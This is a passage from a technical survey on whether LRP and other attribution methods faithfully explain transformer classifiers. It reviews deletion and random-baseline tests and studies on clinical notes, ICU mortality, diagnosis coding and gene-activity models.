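| SST, integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| SST, leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| IMDB, AttnLRP | 0.25 | 3.72 | −2.64 | 6.36 |
| IMDB, CP-LRP | 0.26 | 3.73 | −3.02 | 6.75 |
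| IMDB, integrated gradients | 0.00 | 1.98 | 2.70 | −0.72 |
| IMDB, leave-one-out | 1.00 | 2.20 | −0.94 | 3.14 |

Both versions of LRP did far better than integrated gradients. On IMDB, removing the top words in the integrated gradients ranking first left the output higher than removing the bottom words first, the opposite of what a useful ranking would produce. LRP also beat attention rollout, which had gaps of 0.35 on SST and 1.47 on IMDB.

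It is less clear which version of LRP is better. On SST, CP-LRP's correlation with leave-one-out is more than twice AttnLRP's, but AttnLRP has a slightly larger gap. On IMDB, the correlations are almost equal and CP-LRP has the larger gap. You et al. write that CP-LRP lags behind AttnLRP on deletion measures, but their results show this only on SST. They suggest that the correlations are closer on IMDB because longer texts contain more words that carry related information.

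### Why two reasonable tests disagree

A ranking can do well on one test and badly on the other. Suppose a film review contains the words "superb", "moving" and "plot". The model adds 2.6 to the logit if "superb", "moving" or both are present, and 0.4 if "plot" is present, so the complete review gets 3.0.

Removing either "superb" or "moving" alone changes nothing, because the other word is still there. Leave-one-out therefore gives scores of 0, 0 and 0.4. An attribution method that split the 2.6 evenly between the two words would give 1.3, 1.3 and 0.4. The correlation between these two sets of scores is −1, the lowest possible value.

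The deletion test gives the opposite result. Removing "superb", "moving" and "plot" in the attribution method's order takes the logit to 3.0, 0.4 and 0, an average of 1.13. Leave-one-out puts "plot" first, and its order gives 2.6, 2.6 and 0, an average of 1.73. A lower average is better in this test, so the attribution method outperforms leave-one-out.

BERT shows the same effect on real text. On both datasets, the leave-one-out ranking has a smaller gap than either version of LRP, and on IMDB its gap is less than half of either LRP version's. Leave-one-out measures the effect of removing each word on its own exactly, but its scores don't predict what happens when several words are removed together.

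The gap can also hide a difference between methods. On SST, AttnLRP was better at finding the words whose removal lowered the output, while CP-LRP was better at finding words whose removal had little effect, so their gaps were almost equal. Someone who wants to highlight only the five most important words in a note should care more about the first ability, and can measure it using only the early steps of the most-relevant-first curve.

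The right test therefore depends on how people will read the explanation. If a clinician will read a highlight as "the risk would have been lower without this word", correlation with leave-one-out is the more direct check. If they will read the highlights as "these words together produced the prediction", the deletion test is better. Reporting only one of the two scores doesn't show whether the other reading is safe.

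### Newer language models

Jantsch and colleagues tested Layer-wise Target Propagation on newer models without including LRP, but their results are indirect evidence about LRP because the method's default settings match AttnLRP on gated models. They set the embeddings of selected tokens to zero and measured the probability of the correct next token. Their score is *recovery*, the probability that remains when the model receives only the top-ranked tokens, minus disruption, and higher scores are better.

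The tasks were completing factual statements, answering questions about a paragraph, and classifying film reviews. The attention column gives the best result from three ways of using attention weights.

| Model and task | Target propagation | Integrated gradients | Attention | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 28.09 | 14.57 | 19.57 | 8.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, questions | 74.78 | 61.61 | 72.40 | 1.75 |
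| Llama 3.1 8B, reviews | 30.17 | 11.12 | 11.89 | 1.49 |
| Qwen3 4B, facts | 15.83 | 8.63 | 14.79 | 8.12 |
| Qwen3 4B, questions | 81.93 | 8.60 | 79.86 | 1.11 |
| Mistral 7B, facts | 36.07 | 28.42 | 23.66 | 6.71 |
| Mistral 7B, questions | 62.91 | 47.31 | 55.21 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, facts | 31.03 | 9.10 | 21.55 | 9.79 |

Target propagation beat integrated gradients and attention in every row. It lost to DePass, a method that follows each token's contribution forwards through the network, on factual statements with Qwen3 (15.83 compared with 20.50), and to average attention on film reviews with the older Llama 2 (26.32 compared with 31.85).

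Attention did almost as well as LRP on the questions, probably because the answer was a short phrase in the paragraph that the model only had to find and copy. LRP's lead was much larger on film reviews with Llama 3.1, where the model has to weigh evidence from different parts of the text. Predicting readmission from a note is more like the film review task.

The method's default settings scored 30.17 on the IMDB film reviews, but 38.26 with the same model in a separate test of the method's settings. A difference of a few points between two methods on this dataset may therefore mean little.

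*Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) tests LRP on models of gene activity, including versions of the language models Gemma 2 and Pythia. LRP had the highest deletion score on every model, at 1.283, 0.945 and 5.140, compared with −0.600, −0.121 and 0.268 for gradient times input. This makes it less likely that LRP's advantage is limited to film reviews, though removing genes from a list can't damage grammar the way removing words from a sentence can.

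### The problem of unnatural text

The main objection to deletion tests is that they give the model text unlike anything it learned from. The passage about the man with heart failure mentions "acute on chronic diastolic heart failure, fluid overload and sepsis". After a few removals, it might read "acute on diastolic, overload and". If the predicted risk then falls, the model may have lost evidence it relied on, or it may handle broken text badly.

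In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) incorporate this objection by calling an attribution faithful only if it correctly predicts the effect of a change to the input and the model's training covered that kind of change. An ordinary model that has never read texts with missing words fails the second requirement, however well the attribution predicts the effect of removing words. By this standard, most published deletion scores measure how models extrapolate.

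This objection weakens comparisons between methods less than it weakens individual scores, since the tester damages the text in the same way for every method. But a method could still score better than others by choosing words that hold sentences together, such as verbs, if removing them disrupted the model's prediction more than removing real evidence did. Leave-one-out is less affected because only one word is missing at a time, although You and colleagues acknowledge that even their masking may produce unfamiliar inputs.

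Researchers have responded by comparing explanations with random words under more than one kind of removal, controlling how much of the text remains, and changing the model's training.

### Random words and two kinds of removal

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, compare each explanation with random sets of words of the same size. They keep the top 20% of tokens, remove the rest and measure how much of the prediction remains:

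$$\text{retention}=\frac{s(r)-s(\emptyset)}{s(x)-s(\emptyset)}$$

Here $s(x)$ is the model's score for the complete text, $s(r)$ its score when only the chosen words remain, and $s(\emptyset)$ its score for an empty text. The same test is then repeated with 50 random sets of words. The *win rate* is the percentage of random sets that the explanation beats, so an explanation no better than chance should have a win rate of about 50%.

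For example, a model rates the phrase "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with a score of 0.78. An empty text scores 0.50. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72, so these two words retain 0.22 of the original 0.28 increase over the empty text, or 79%. They beat 46 of the 50 random pairs, a win rate of 92%.

The second kind of removal replaces the unwanted words with words from other texts, excluding any that strongly suggest a label, so the text keeps its original length. With replacements, the same two words score only 0.61, their retention falls to 39%, and their win rate falls to 68%. This is much weaker evidence for the same explanation.

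Basu and Chakraborty applied both kinds of removal to seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four English datasets, using 500 texts from each. They tested attention weights and gradients, but not LRP. Three results matter for anyone who plans to test LRP in the same way:

- With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and method had a win rate below 50%. Gradients accounted for 14 of them, and often gave the highest scores to words like "a" at the start of a sentence. Half of the 18 were between 45% and 50%, though, which is close to chance.
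- The largest difference between the two kinds of removal was 44 percentage points. When Llama 3.2 judged whether one sentence followed from another, attention had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. The gradient stayed at about 83% with both, so the choice of removal decided which method came out ahead.
- Deletion usually gave higher win rates on short texts, but replacement did so for most models on the long IMDB reviews. For Llama 3.2, the IMDB figures were 71.3% with deletion and 91.8% with replacement.

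The last result is relevant to discharge summaries because they are long. Deleting 80% of a long text leaves disconnected words, which may make a good explanation look worse than it is. Replacing words isn't neutral either, because it can introduce misleading evidence. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting results for both methods and treating any difference as uncertainty about the explanation.

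Other ways of removing words can change the result even more. On short film-review texts, GPT-2's attention had a win rate of 59.8% when the researchers deleted words but only about 13% when they replaced them with markers. They conclude that these markers produce meaningless output in generative models and use them only for encoders.

#### Why random comparisons matter

A large drop in the output after words are removed is weak evidence by itself that an explanation is faithful. In a related experiment, Basu and Chakraborty removed steps from models' written reasoning instead of words from the input. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters classifying film reviews, comprehensiveness (the size of the drop) was high, at 0.86, but the win rate was only 20%, so removing random steps usually did more damage. Across 120 such tests, the two measures led to different verdicts in 44% of cases,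 and comprehensiveness gave the more favourable verdict in 92% of those.

The random comparison also supports the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility. Basu and Chakraborty used a dataset in which people had marked the words that justified each answer. They correlated the win rate with the overlap between the model's top words and the marked words. Across three models and both attribution methods, the correlation stayed between -0.04 and 0.04. With about 400 texts per model, they could have missed a weak relationship, but agreement with people clearly could not replace testing the model.

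#### A trap in the encoder results

In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty tested LIME, integrated gradients, attention and gradients on BERT, and counted how many individual explanations were significantly better than random words. On short film-review texts, 11.4% of LIME's explanations passed, and none from the other methods did. On IMDB, 57.4% of gradient explanations and 33.2% of attention explanations passed, but none from integrated gradients or LIME did.

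The test's design explains some of these zeros. With 100 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, even if an explanation beats every set. The researchers also corrected for testing 500 texts at once. Under their correction, no explanation can pass unless at least 50 do, so the share that passes is either zero or at least 10%. A method with strong explanations for only 40 texts would therefore score zero.

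A hospital that wanted to test LRP on individual notes could avoid this problem by using many more random sets. With 1,000 sets, some explanations would pass if at least five of the 500 were strong. This would take ten times as many model runs, which is practical for a model as small as ClinicalBERT.

### Controlling how much text remains

Another group of tests, called *soft* tests, is designed to avoid removing words abruptly. These tests keep each word at random, with a probability equal to its attribution score, so a word with a score of 0.9 is kept in about nine trials out of ten. They measure how much the model's output changes, averaged over many trials, then repeat the process with the probabilities reversed so that the important words are usually removed.

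Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a serious flaw in this approach. A method that gives high scores to everything keeps more of the text, so the output stays closer to the original. On IMDB reviews with Llama 3.1, random scores kept about 80 words on average, while integrated gradients kept 18. Random scores came second out of the eight methods on sufficiency, with 0.132 compared with 0.089 for integrated gradients (higher is better in this version of the measure).

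Huang and Chan's correction raises all of a method's scores to one power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of the words. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 keep half of the words on average. Squaring them gives 0.81, 0.16 and 0.04, which keep about a third, and the ranking of the words stays the same. Huang and Chan repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and combine the results into one score.

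With this correction, random scores fell to last place on average for sufficiency on both Llama 3.1 and Mistral. But for comprehensiveness on short film-review texts with Mistral, random scores beat all eight attribution methods, including the one Huang and Chan designed. Most methods did better than random only when more than half of the text was involved. The researchers can't tell whether this is because the models need a lot of context for the task or because the methods rank the most important words in the wrong order.

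Huang and Chan did not include LRP in their test. The test requires scores between 0 and 1, but relevance can be negative, so it would have to be run on a modified version of LRP. Replacing negative relevances with zero would treat evidence against readmission as irrelevant, while shifting all the scores upwards would give irrelevant words a moderate chance of being kept.

Huang and Chan run the test in two ways, which would be especially useful for comparing CP-LRP with AttnLRP. In one, the model recalculates its attention weights after words are removed. In the other, it keeps the weights from the complete text, so only the content of the missing words is lost. CP-LRP also treats the attention weights as fixed. If AttnLRP did better only when the weights could change, that would be good evidence that it captures how words direct attention.

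The correction makes comparisons fairer, but it doesn't make the texts natural. Huang and Chan remove a word by setting its embedding to zero, and they acknowledge that the resulting input may still differ from anything a model processes in ordinary use.

### Changing the training

The most direct reply to the objection is to fine-tune the model on texts with missing words before testing its explanations, as F-Fidelity does. Basu and Chakraborty argue that this tests explanations of the fine-tuned model, not the one in use. If a hospital already has a readmission model, a good explanation of a fine-tuned copy may not be a good explanation of the original.

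Retraining a model from scratch without the top-ranked words also does not establish whether the original model relied on them. If the new model performs worse, the removed words contained useful information, but the original model may not have used it. If the new model performs just as well, it may have learned to rely on other words that carry the same information.

Madsen and colleagues avoid this difficulty by training the deployed model itself on texts with missing words. Their company, Guide Labs, trained Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to reconstruct texts in which varying numbers of tokens were hidden, so hiding a token gives the model a kind of input it has seen many times. They report that its average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Their method directly measures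 the effect of hiding each token, so the results don't show how well LRP would work on such a model.

ClinicalBERT falls between Steerling-8B and an ordinary generative model. Its first stage of training included the marker for a hidden word, but its fine-tuning did not train it to assign risk when words are missing. Hiding a few words with this marker is probably a fairer test of the model than deleting them, but hiding most of a note would take it well beyond its training. A hospital developing a new classifier could also hide random words during fine-tuning, provided that it deploys the resulting model and checks that the model's predictions on complete notes are still accurate.

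## What tests on clinical text and health records have found

Most of the deletion tests described so far used film reviews. Clinical notes are usually longer, repeat the same findings and contain a lot of template text, so a method that works on reviews could fail on them. Several research teams have applied LRP to clinical text or coded health records, but only some checked whether the model relied on the words that LRP ranked highest.

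### A deletion test on care assessments

The most direct of these tests is in *Explaining care need assessment surveys* (Şerbetci, Blüher and colleagues, 2025), which studied 72,680 applications for long-term care benefits from Berlin and Brandenburg in Germany. For each application, an assessor, usually a care professional, interviews the applicant, fills in a questionnaire and writes notes. The questionnaire covers six areas of life, including mobility, cognitive skills and self-sufficiency, each given a level from 0 to 4. A weighted total gives an overall care level from 0 to 5. After removing any notes about the outcome, the researchers trained models to predict all seven levels from the rest.

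Their main model was medbert.de, a BERT model trained on German medical text. It accepts only 512 tokens, and the applications averaged about 1,500, so the researchers cut each application into overlapping 512-token segments. They ran the model on every segment and combined the resulting vectors by taking their average and maximum. A classifier then made one prediction from the combined vector. An explanation can therefore start from a single score and cover the whole application, which isn't possible when a program scores each segment separately and merges the probabilities afterwards.

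The transformer predicted the overall care level much better when given the whole text in segments (F1 of 71.7 out of 100) than when given only the first 512 tokens (55.0). F1 combines the share of a model's predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds. With only the first 512 tokens, the transformer did worse than a simple linear model based on word counts, which scored 57.6. For the explanations, the researchers merged the levels into three groups (0, 1–2 and 3–5), which raised F1 to 85.3 for the transformer and 79.6 for the linear model.

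They then compared LRP with attention, integrated gradients, gradient times activation (a close relative of gradient times input) and random removal. They cite Ali and colleagues' rules for LRP, so the method was CP-LRP. They removed tokens from each text in the order each method ranked them, recalculating F1 for the overall care level along the way. Removing the words that LRP ranked highest lowered F1 far more than any other method did, and integrated gradients came second. After they had removed every token, F1 was about 0.35 for all the methods, close to what guessing among three groups would give.

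This test differs slightly from the usual one because F1 compares the model's predictions with the assessors' levels, whereas faithfulness concerns only the model's own output. Suppose the model wrongly puts an applicant in the highest group because of the words "home respirator". A faithful explanation would rank those words first, but removing them might correct the prediction and raise F1, which would count against the explanation. This probably had little effect on the comparison because the model was usually right.

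The article shows the results as curves without a summary score, so readers can't compare the size of LRP's lead with its lead on film reviews. The researchers also used only one kind of removal, and Basu and Chakraborty found that changing the kind of removal can change which method performs best. Still, LRP's wide lead over four alternatives on thousands of real care notes is good evidence that its advantage isn't limited to film reviews.

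### From single texts to lists of phrases

Şerbetci and colleagues wanted to help experts improve the lists of criteria that assessors use, not to automate the assessments. To find out which circumstances go with a need for care, they had to combine thousands of explanations into one list of phrases for each area of life.

They added up the relevances of the tokens in each word, then averaged over phrases of up to three words. They discarded negative relevance because they found it ambiguous, so the lists can't show what counted against a need for care. Averaging each phrase's relevance over the texts put very rare phrases at the top, most of which occurred only once or twice in the whole collection. A second approach favoured phrases that mattered to one area in particular. It multiplied each phrase's combined relevance by a weight:

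$$w_j=1-\frac{H_j-H_{\min}}{H_{\max}-H_{\min}},\qquad H_j=-\sum_t p_{tj}\log p_{tj}$$

Here $p_{tj}$ is the share of phrase $j$'s relevance that belongs to prediction task $t$, and $H_j$ is the entropy of these shares, which is high when the relevance is spread evenly over the tasks. The minimum and maximum are taken over all phrases. If the lowest entropy is 0 and the highest is that of a phrase whose relevance is spread evenly over all seven tasks, that phrase gets a weight of 0. In the same case, a phrase with 90% of its relevance in one task and 10% in another gets 0.83.

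With this weighting, LRP's top phrases for cognitive skills included "patchy" and "short-term memory patchy". For self-sufficiency they included "body care" and "must be cut small", which presumably refers to food.

For each method, one of the researchers then judged whether each of the 140 top phrases (20 for each of the seven tasks) belonged to the area it was listed under.

| Method | Right area | Wrong area | Irrelevant |
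|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, weighted | 0.87 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| LRP, weighted | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients, averaged | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| LRP, averaged | 0.83 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Linear model, best version | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.24 |

LRP and integrated gradients performed about equally well here. Şerbetci and colleagues write that LRP did worse, but the difference was 0.01, or one or two phrases out of 140.

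The researchers also ran a deletion test, removing words from 500 test texts in the order of the combined lists and recording how far the logit for the correct level fell. Following the weighted list from integrated gradients lowered the logit about as much as removing words in random order, even though this method had received the best human rating. One list for the whole collection is a crude guide to any single text, which may partly explain the result. Still, it is a clear example from care notes of an explanation that seems plausible to a person but is not faithful to the model.

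The human rating is weak evidence. The only rater was also an author, who judged whether each phrase fitted an area of life, and the weighting is designed to favour phrases that do. The deletion test is stronger evidence, but it covers only one model and one collection of documents. The task also differs from most clinical predictions because the assessor who writes the notes also recommends the care level, so the model is partly recovering a judgement that the writer had already formed. Predicting a diagnosis or a readmission may require the model to combine evidence in ways that this task doesn't.

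#### Explaining the model's mistakes

The researchers also used LRP on cases where the model predicted a higher level than the assessor had given. They interpreted the top phrases, such as "home respirator", as risk factors for greater need, but some of the phrases suggest faults in the model. When it wrongly predicted some loss of self-sufficiency in tasks such as washing and dressing, the top phrases included "angry defensive", "anxiety" and "hallucinations daily". These describe behaviour and mental health, which the questionnaire scores separately. The model may have learned that people with such symptoms often need help with washing, and applied this to applicants who didn't need it.

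The word "not", which occurred 1,886 times, topped the list for one type of error in the overall level, but a reader can't tell from the score for that word alone what was negated. Most of the other phrases in these lists occurred only once or twice, so they should be checked before being treated as findings.

### Predicting death in intensive care

Li, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *XAI for In-hospital Mortality Prediction via Multimodal ICU Data*, applied LRP to a model that uses three kinds of data from a patient's first 24 hours in intensive care to predict whether the patient will die in hospital. One transformer processes up to 512 words of notes, using ClinicalBERT's embeddings. Another processes hourly clinical observations, and a third processes signals from bedside monitors. A small network combines their outputs into one probability. Only 4,729 stays had all three kinds of data,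 and 485 of those patients died.

The observations were the most useful single source, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.842, compared with 0.786 for the notes and 0.728 for the monitor signals. All three together gave an AUC of 0.858.

#### The LRP variant

Li and colleagues' method, LRPTrans, computes gradient times input while holding the attention weights and the variance in layer normalisation constant, the same two changes that CP-LRP makes. They state that the relevances from all three sources add up to the predicted probability of death. That can't be right if the calculation follows the paper's equations, which take the gradient of the probability.

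To see why, let $z$ be the difference between the two class logits and $p$ the probability of death. The gradient of $p$ is $p(1-p)$ times the gradient of $z$. If the relevances for $z$ add up to $z$, the relevances for $p$ add up to

$$p(1-p)\,z$$

With $z=2$, the probability is 0.88 but the relevances add up to 0.21. With $z=4$, the probability rises to 0.98 and the total falls to 0.07. This doesn't change the ranking of words by relevance within one patient's notes, but it distorts averages over patients, because the patients whose deaths the model predicted most confidently contribute least. Starting the propagation from the logit difference would avoid the problem.

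#### The removal test

Li and colleagues tested each of the three transformers separately. They removed inputs in order of absolute relevance, lowest first, and averaged the AUC over all the steps. A higher average is better because removing unimportant inputs should lower the AUC only slightly.

| Method | Notes | Observations | Monitor signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRPTrans | 0.755 | 0.777 | 0.708 |
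| Integrated gradients | 0.755 | 0.774 | 0.703 |
| Plain gradient times input | 0.744 | 0.767 | 0.708 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.731 | 0.770 | 0.696 |
| Attention rollout | 0.712 | 0.772 | 0.697 |
| Random | 0.705 | 0.745 | 0.693 |

The paper labels plain gradient times input "LRP", which could mislead a reader who looks only at the scores. It also concludes that LRPTrans performed best on every kind of data, but LRPTrans tied with integrated gradients on the notes and with plain gradient times input on the monitor signals, and it led integrated gradients by 0.003 on the observations. The paper gives no margin of error for these scores, and the test set contained only 121 deaths, so the 0.003 lead is little evidence that LRPTrans is better.

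On the notes, LRPTrans and integrated gradients did clearly better than either form of attention, and holding the attention weights and variance constant improved on plain gradient times input by 0.011. Attention did relatively well on the observations. The researchers suggest this is because those networks have fewer layers, so the information is processed less after each attention step.

This result is much less favourable to LRP than the German care assessments, where integrated gradients came a distant second to it. Test design may explain some of the difference. Li and colleagues only tested removing the least relevant inputs first, which measures how well a method finds words the model doesn't need. This gives little evidence of whether the top-ranked words produced the prediction, and You and colleagues found that a method can be better at one of these tasks than the other.

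The test also leaves out the combined model, although the paper's explanations of individual patients come from it. The results don't show that LRP divides relevance correctly between a note and a heart-rate signal.

#### What the explanations highlighted

Li and colleagues looked for the most influential words by averaging the relevance over all 485 patients who died. The paper describes these patients as test cases, but by its own count 364 of them were in the training set. The word that contributed most to predictions of death was "arrest", as in cardiac arrest, while "normal", "stable" and "clear" counted against that prediction. A perfect score of 15 on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness, lowered the predicted risk, and scores from 3 to 7 raised it.

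These findings agree with medical knowledge, which makes them plausible, but they don't show that LRP found the right words. The researchers had also narrowed the candidates by excluding word pieces and any token that occurred 100 or fewer times. Mu and Chen's mortality model treated a normal abdomen as a sign that the patient would die, which illustrates that a list of sensible words can be incomplete.

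In one case study, the method highlighted "unresponsive" and "dnr/dni" in the notes of a patient who died. The abbreviations record a decision not to resuscitate or intubate. The researchers had deleted words like "die" and "dying" so that the notes would not reveal the outcome, but they left these abbreviations in. As with the surgeons' discharge plans, the prediction draws on a judgement that the staff or family had already made.

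### Highlights without a test

The readmission example that opened this reference comes from a study by Taylor and colleagues, who showed LRP's highlights on a single passage and judged them by eye, but did not test them. Their appendix gives only the basic LRP rule. They mention that large models need special rules for different layers, but don't specify which they used for attention, softmax or normalisation. Without suitable rules, relevance can explode or vanish as it passes through a transformer, so the highlights could be wrong because of the implementation alone.

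The researchers were mainly interested in InfoCal, a model with a built-in explanation. One part selects words from the note, and another predicts from those words alone. This guarantees that the unselected words didn't reach the part that predicts, which LRP highlights can't guarantee, but it doesn't explain why the first part chose those words. InfoCal also performed much worse than ClinicalBERT, with an AUC of 0.689 compared with 0.805, and slightly worse than logistic regression on word counts, which had an AUC of 0.702. The researchers attributed this partly to InfoCal's lack of training on medical text.

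They conclude that a full investigation will probably need clinician-written explanations for comparison. These would show how closely the highlights match clinical judgement. A deletion test on the same passages would take less effort and would help show whether ClinicalBERT used the highlighted words.

### Simulated records with known causes

To address the missing ground truth, Cheong, Meharizghi and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability of Traditional and Deep Learning Models on Longitudinal Healthcare Records*, created medical insurance claims in which the causes of the outcome were known. Their model was an LSTM, so the results are relevant to LRP for health records but not to the LRP rules for transformers.

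Each simulated patient had a sequence of up to 30 events. Some events raised the risk of a bad outcome, some lowered it and some had no effect. For example, a heart attack, an enlarged ventricle and sleep apnoea together gave a 90% chance of a bad outcome, while treatment with beta blockers and ACE inhibitors gave 10%. Each irrelevant event made up about 6% of all events, compared with less than 1% for each event that mattered, so a method that highlighted frequent events would fail. In a second set of simulated records, recent events had more influence than old ones.

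LRP and SHAP both gave reliable explanations of the LSTM, for single patients and over the whole dataset. Attention-based explanations were poor even though the model predicted well. Cheong and colleagues also rated LRP and SHAP on the LSTM above SHAP on XGBoost, a widely used decision-tree method.

This is a stronger test than asking whether highlights look sensible, but the researchers knew only what caused the outcomes, not what the LSTM had learned. They report that models with too many parameters predicted about as well as smaller ones but had worse explanations. The larger models may really have come to depend on irrelevant events, in which case LRP would score poorly on this test even though its explanations were accurate.

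Cheong and colleagues repeated the comparison on claims from Medicare, the US insurance scheme for older people, using a model that predicts infection with the gut bacterium *C. difficile*. They checked the explanations against a list of known risk factors. Almost half of the roughly 1,000 events in the data were on that list, so even a random ranking would look fairly good.

### Integrated gradients and SHAP on medical abstracts

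Researchers have also carefully tested alternatives to LRP on medical text. In *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model*, Zhou, Saha and colleagues (2026) used BioLinkBERT, a BERT model for biomedical text, to classify published studies by whether their methods were rigorous. They chose 200 studies spread evenly over the model's range of predicted probabilities, so the sample contained many hard cases.

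In their deletion test, they masked the tokens with positive scores in order and recorded how far the probability fell. They then restored the text, masked the tokens with negative scores and recorded how far it rose. The average change was 0.225 for integrated gradients and 0.222 for SHAP, with margins of error of about 0.02. Integrated gradients was better at finding words that supported a rating of "rigorous" (0.326 compared with 0.277), while SHAP was slightly better at finding words against it (0.037 compared with 0.026).

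The two methods had almost equal overall scores on the deletion test, but they often disagreed about individual tokens, and the correlation between their token scores was only 0.367. A good deletion score therefore doesn't identify one correct set of words. A hospital choosing between the methods on this test alone would have no reason to prefer either, yet its staff would see different highlights depending on the choice.

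Zhou and colleagues did not test LRP or random removal, so their scores can't be compared with LRP's. One practical difference is that integrated gradients needs a neutral input and LRP does not, although LRP's rules contain assumptions of their own. For the neutral input, Zhou and colleagues used a text of only padding tokens. The model gave this text an 11.7% probability of being rigorous, while 41.5% of the sample was rigorous. The researchers warn that this may exaggerate the importance of words that support a rigorous rating.

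SHAP also needed less computation than people often assume. The version tested groups tokens together and needed only 86 runs of the model for a 512-token text, far fewer than leave-one-out. LRP would still be quicker, but many hospitals could manage 86 runs of a small encoder.

The researchers also prompted GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, to work out the importance of each token. Over ten rounds, it could mask any tokens and see how BioLinkBERT responded. It scored only 0.025 and 0.029 under two sets of instructions, and cost about a dollar per abstract. It often gave negative scores to tokens that supported a rigorous rating. The test covered one model and one way of prompting it, and newer models may do better.

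### Evidence for diagnosis codes

Hospitals assign standard codes to each patient's diagnoses, mainly for billing and statistics. Models can suggest codes from a discharge summary, but a coder must check that a passage in the summary supports each one. A plausible explanation can help the coder find that passage even if it doesn't reflect the model's reasons for suggesting the code.

Edin, Maistro and colleagues (2024), in *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, introduced AttInGrad, a rival to LRP for this task. It multiplies a token's attention weight by the size of its gradient times input:

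$$s_j=a_j\,\lVert x_j\odot\nabla_{x_j} f\rVert_2$$

Here $x_j$ is the token's embedding, $a_j$ its attention weight for the code, and $f$ the model's output for that code. Neither factor can be negative, so AttInGrad can't show evidence against a code, and its scores don't add up to the logit. Edin and colleagues also found that training a model to resist small changes to its input made its explanations more plausible. Such training changes the model itself, so if it stops the model from relying on stray words, the highlights can become more plausible while staying faithful.

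*The Anatomy of Evidence* (Beckh, Studeny and colleagues, 2025) compared AttInGrad's highlights with 586 pieces of evidence that professional coders had marked in a test set of 61 discharge summaries. The better of two models found at least one correct token in roughly 80% of cases, though exact matches were much less common. Its training had used coders' marks to steer its attention weights to the same places. The other model was trained without these marks and did almost as well, but the researchers still used marked evidence to set the minimum score for a word to count as evidence.

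These figures measure how closely the explanations match evidence marked by human coders. In over a third of the cases, the model had not predicted the code whose evidence the explanation was supposed to show. If a model misses a diagnosis of anaemia because it overlooked the word "anaemia", a faithful explanation should give that word little weight, but this evaluation would count that as a failure. The evaluation also left out false alarms, which a hospital would most want explained, because no coder had marked evidence for a wrong code.

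The coders' marks are also an inconsistent standard. One team marked enough evidence to justify each code, and another marked all the evidence. When both teams gave a note the same code, the second team's evidence should have included the first's, but it did in only 55 of 331 cases.

Some of the mismatches involved drugs used to treat the condition. The highlights for high blood pressure sometimes included "ACE", from the name of a class of drugs, and those for shingles included the antiviral drug acyclovir. Beckh and colleagues ask whether this is confused or correct. A drug alone doesn't justify a code, because many drugs are prescribed for more than one condition. But the highlight may still accurately show what the model relied on, and the coder can see from it that the model may be inferring the disease from the treatment.

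In these tests, models were also more likely to miss a code when the explanation contained few words. A short explanation could therefore be a useful warning sign in practice, whether or not the highlighted words look convincing.

Most earlier evaluations in this field also relied on human judgement. *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (2025) describes several in which physicians or annotators rated how informative the highlights were. One 2022 study measured faithfulness, but only for three disease codes.

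#### A linear stand-in for the coding model

Some researchers explain a complicated model by training a simple one to imitate it. In *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021) did this for DR-CAML, a medical coding network that predates clinical transformers. They trained 8,922 linear models, one for each code, to reproduce DR-CAML's probabilities from the word counts in a discharge summary. Each linear model's weights serve as its explanation.

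On new summaries, the linear models' outputs had a correlation of 0.794 with DR-CAML's. The researchers use this correlation as their measure of faithfulness, but it shows only that the two systems usually reach similar answers, not that they use the same words to reach them. For example, DR-CAML might recognise diabetes from the drug name "metformin", while the linear model uses the word "diabetes". Because the two words often occur together, the predictions would nearly always agree, but the linear model's explanation of DR-CAML would be wrong.

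A linear model based on single-word counts also gives each word the same weight in every note, so it can't represent how "no" negates "pneumonia". LRP explains the original network itself and can give a word different relevance in different sentences. But Wood-Doughty and colleagues point out that a hospital could use the linear model in place of the original, which would make the explanations exact. This might reduce performance. In the German care assessments, the linear model's F1 was about 5 points lower than the transformer's, averaged over the seven tasks with merged levels. Some hospitals might accept that loss for explanations that need no faithfulness test.

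### Models of gene activity

*Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* compares both transformer versions of LRP with other methods, which none of the clinical studies above did. It is the paper cited earlier for LRP's lead over gradient times input, and it tests models of gene activity rather than clinical models. Two of the three models are language models that process gene names as words, and the third, scGPT, is an encoder, like ClinicalBERT. The scores are gaps from the deletion test, so higher is better.

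| Model | CP-LRP | AttnLRP | Integrated gradients | Attention rollout | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (410M) | 1.198 | 1.283 | 1.160 | 0.017 | 0.013 |
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 1.085 | 0.945 | 0.068 | −0.002 | 0.005 |
| scGPT | 4.948 | 5.140 | −1.576 | 0.885 | −0.008 |

The two versions of LRP performed similarly on every model, and both beat every other method. Integrated gradients nearly matched them on Pythia but failed on the other two models. This may help explain why it did well in the mortality study and much worse on the care assessments. Its performance seems to depend heavily on the model, so a good result on one model may not carry over to another that a hospital uses.

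CP-LRP's lead on Gemma 2 is a little surprising, because AttnLRP had its largest gains on models with gated blocks, which Gemma 2 has. The researchers' final rules for Gemma 2 combined CP-LRP's treatment of attention with AttnLRP's equal split of relevance in the gated products. A team can therefore adopt AttnLRP's rules for gates and for attention separately and test the combinations.

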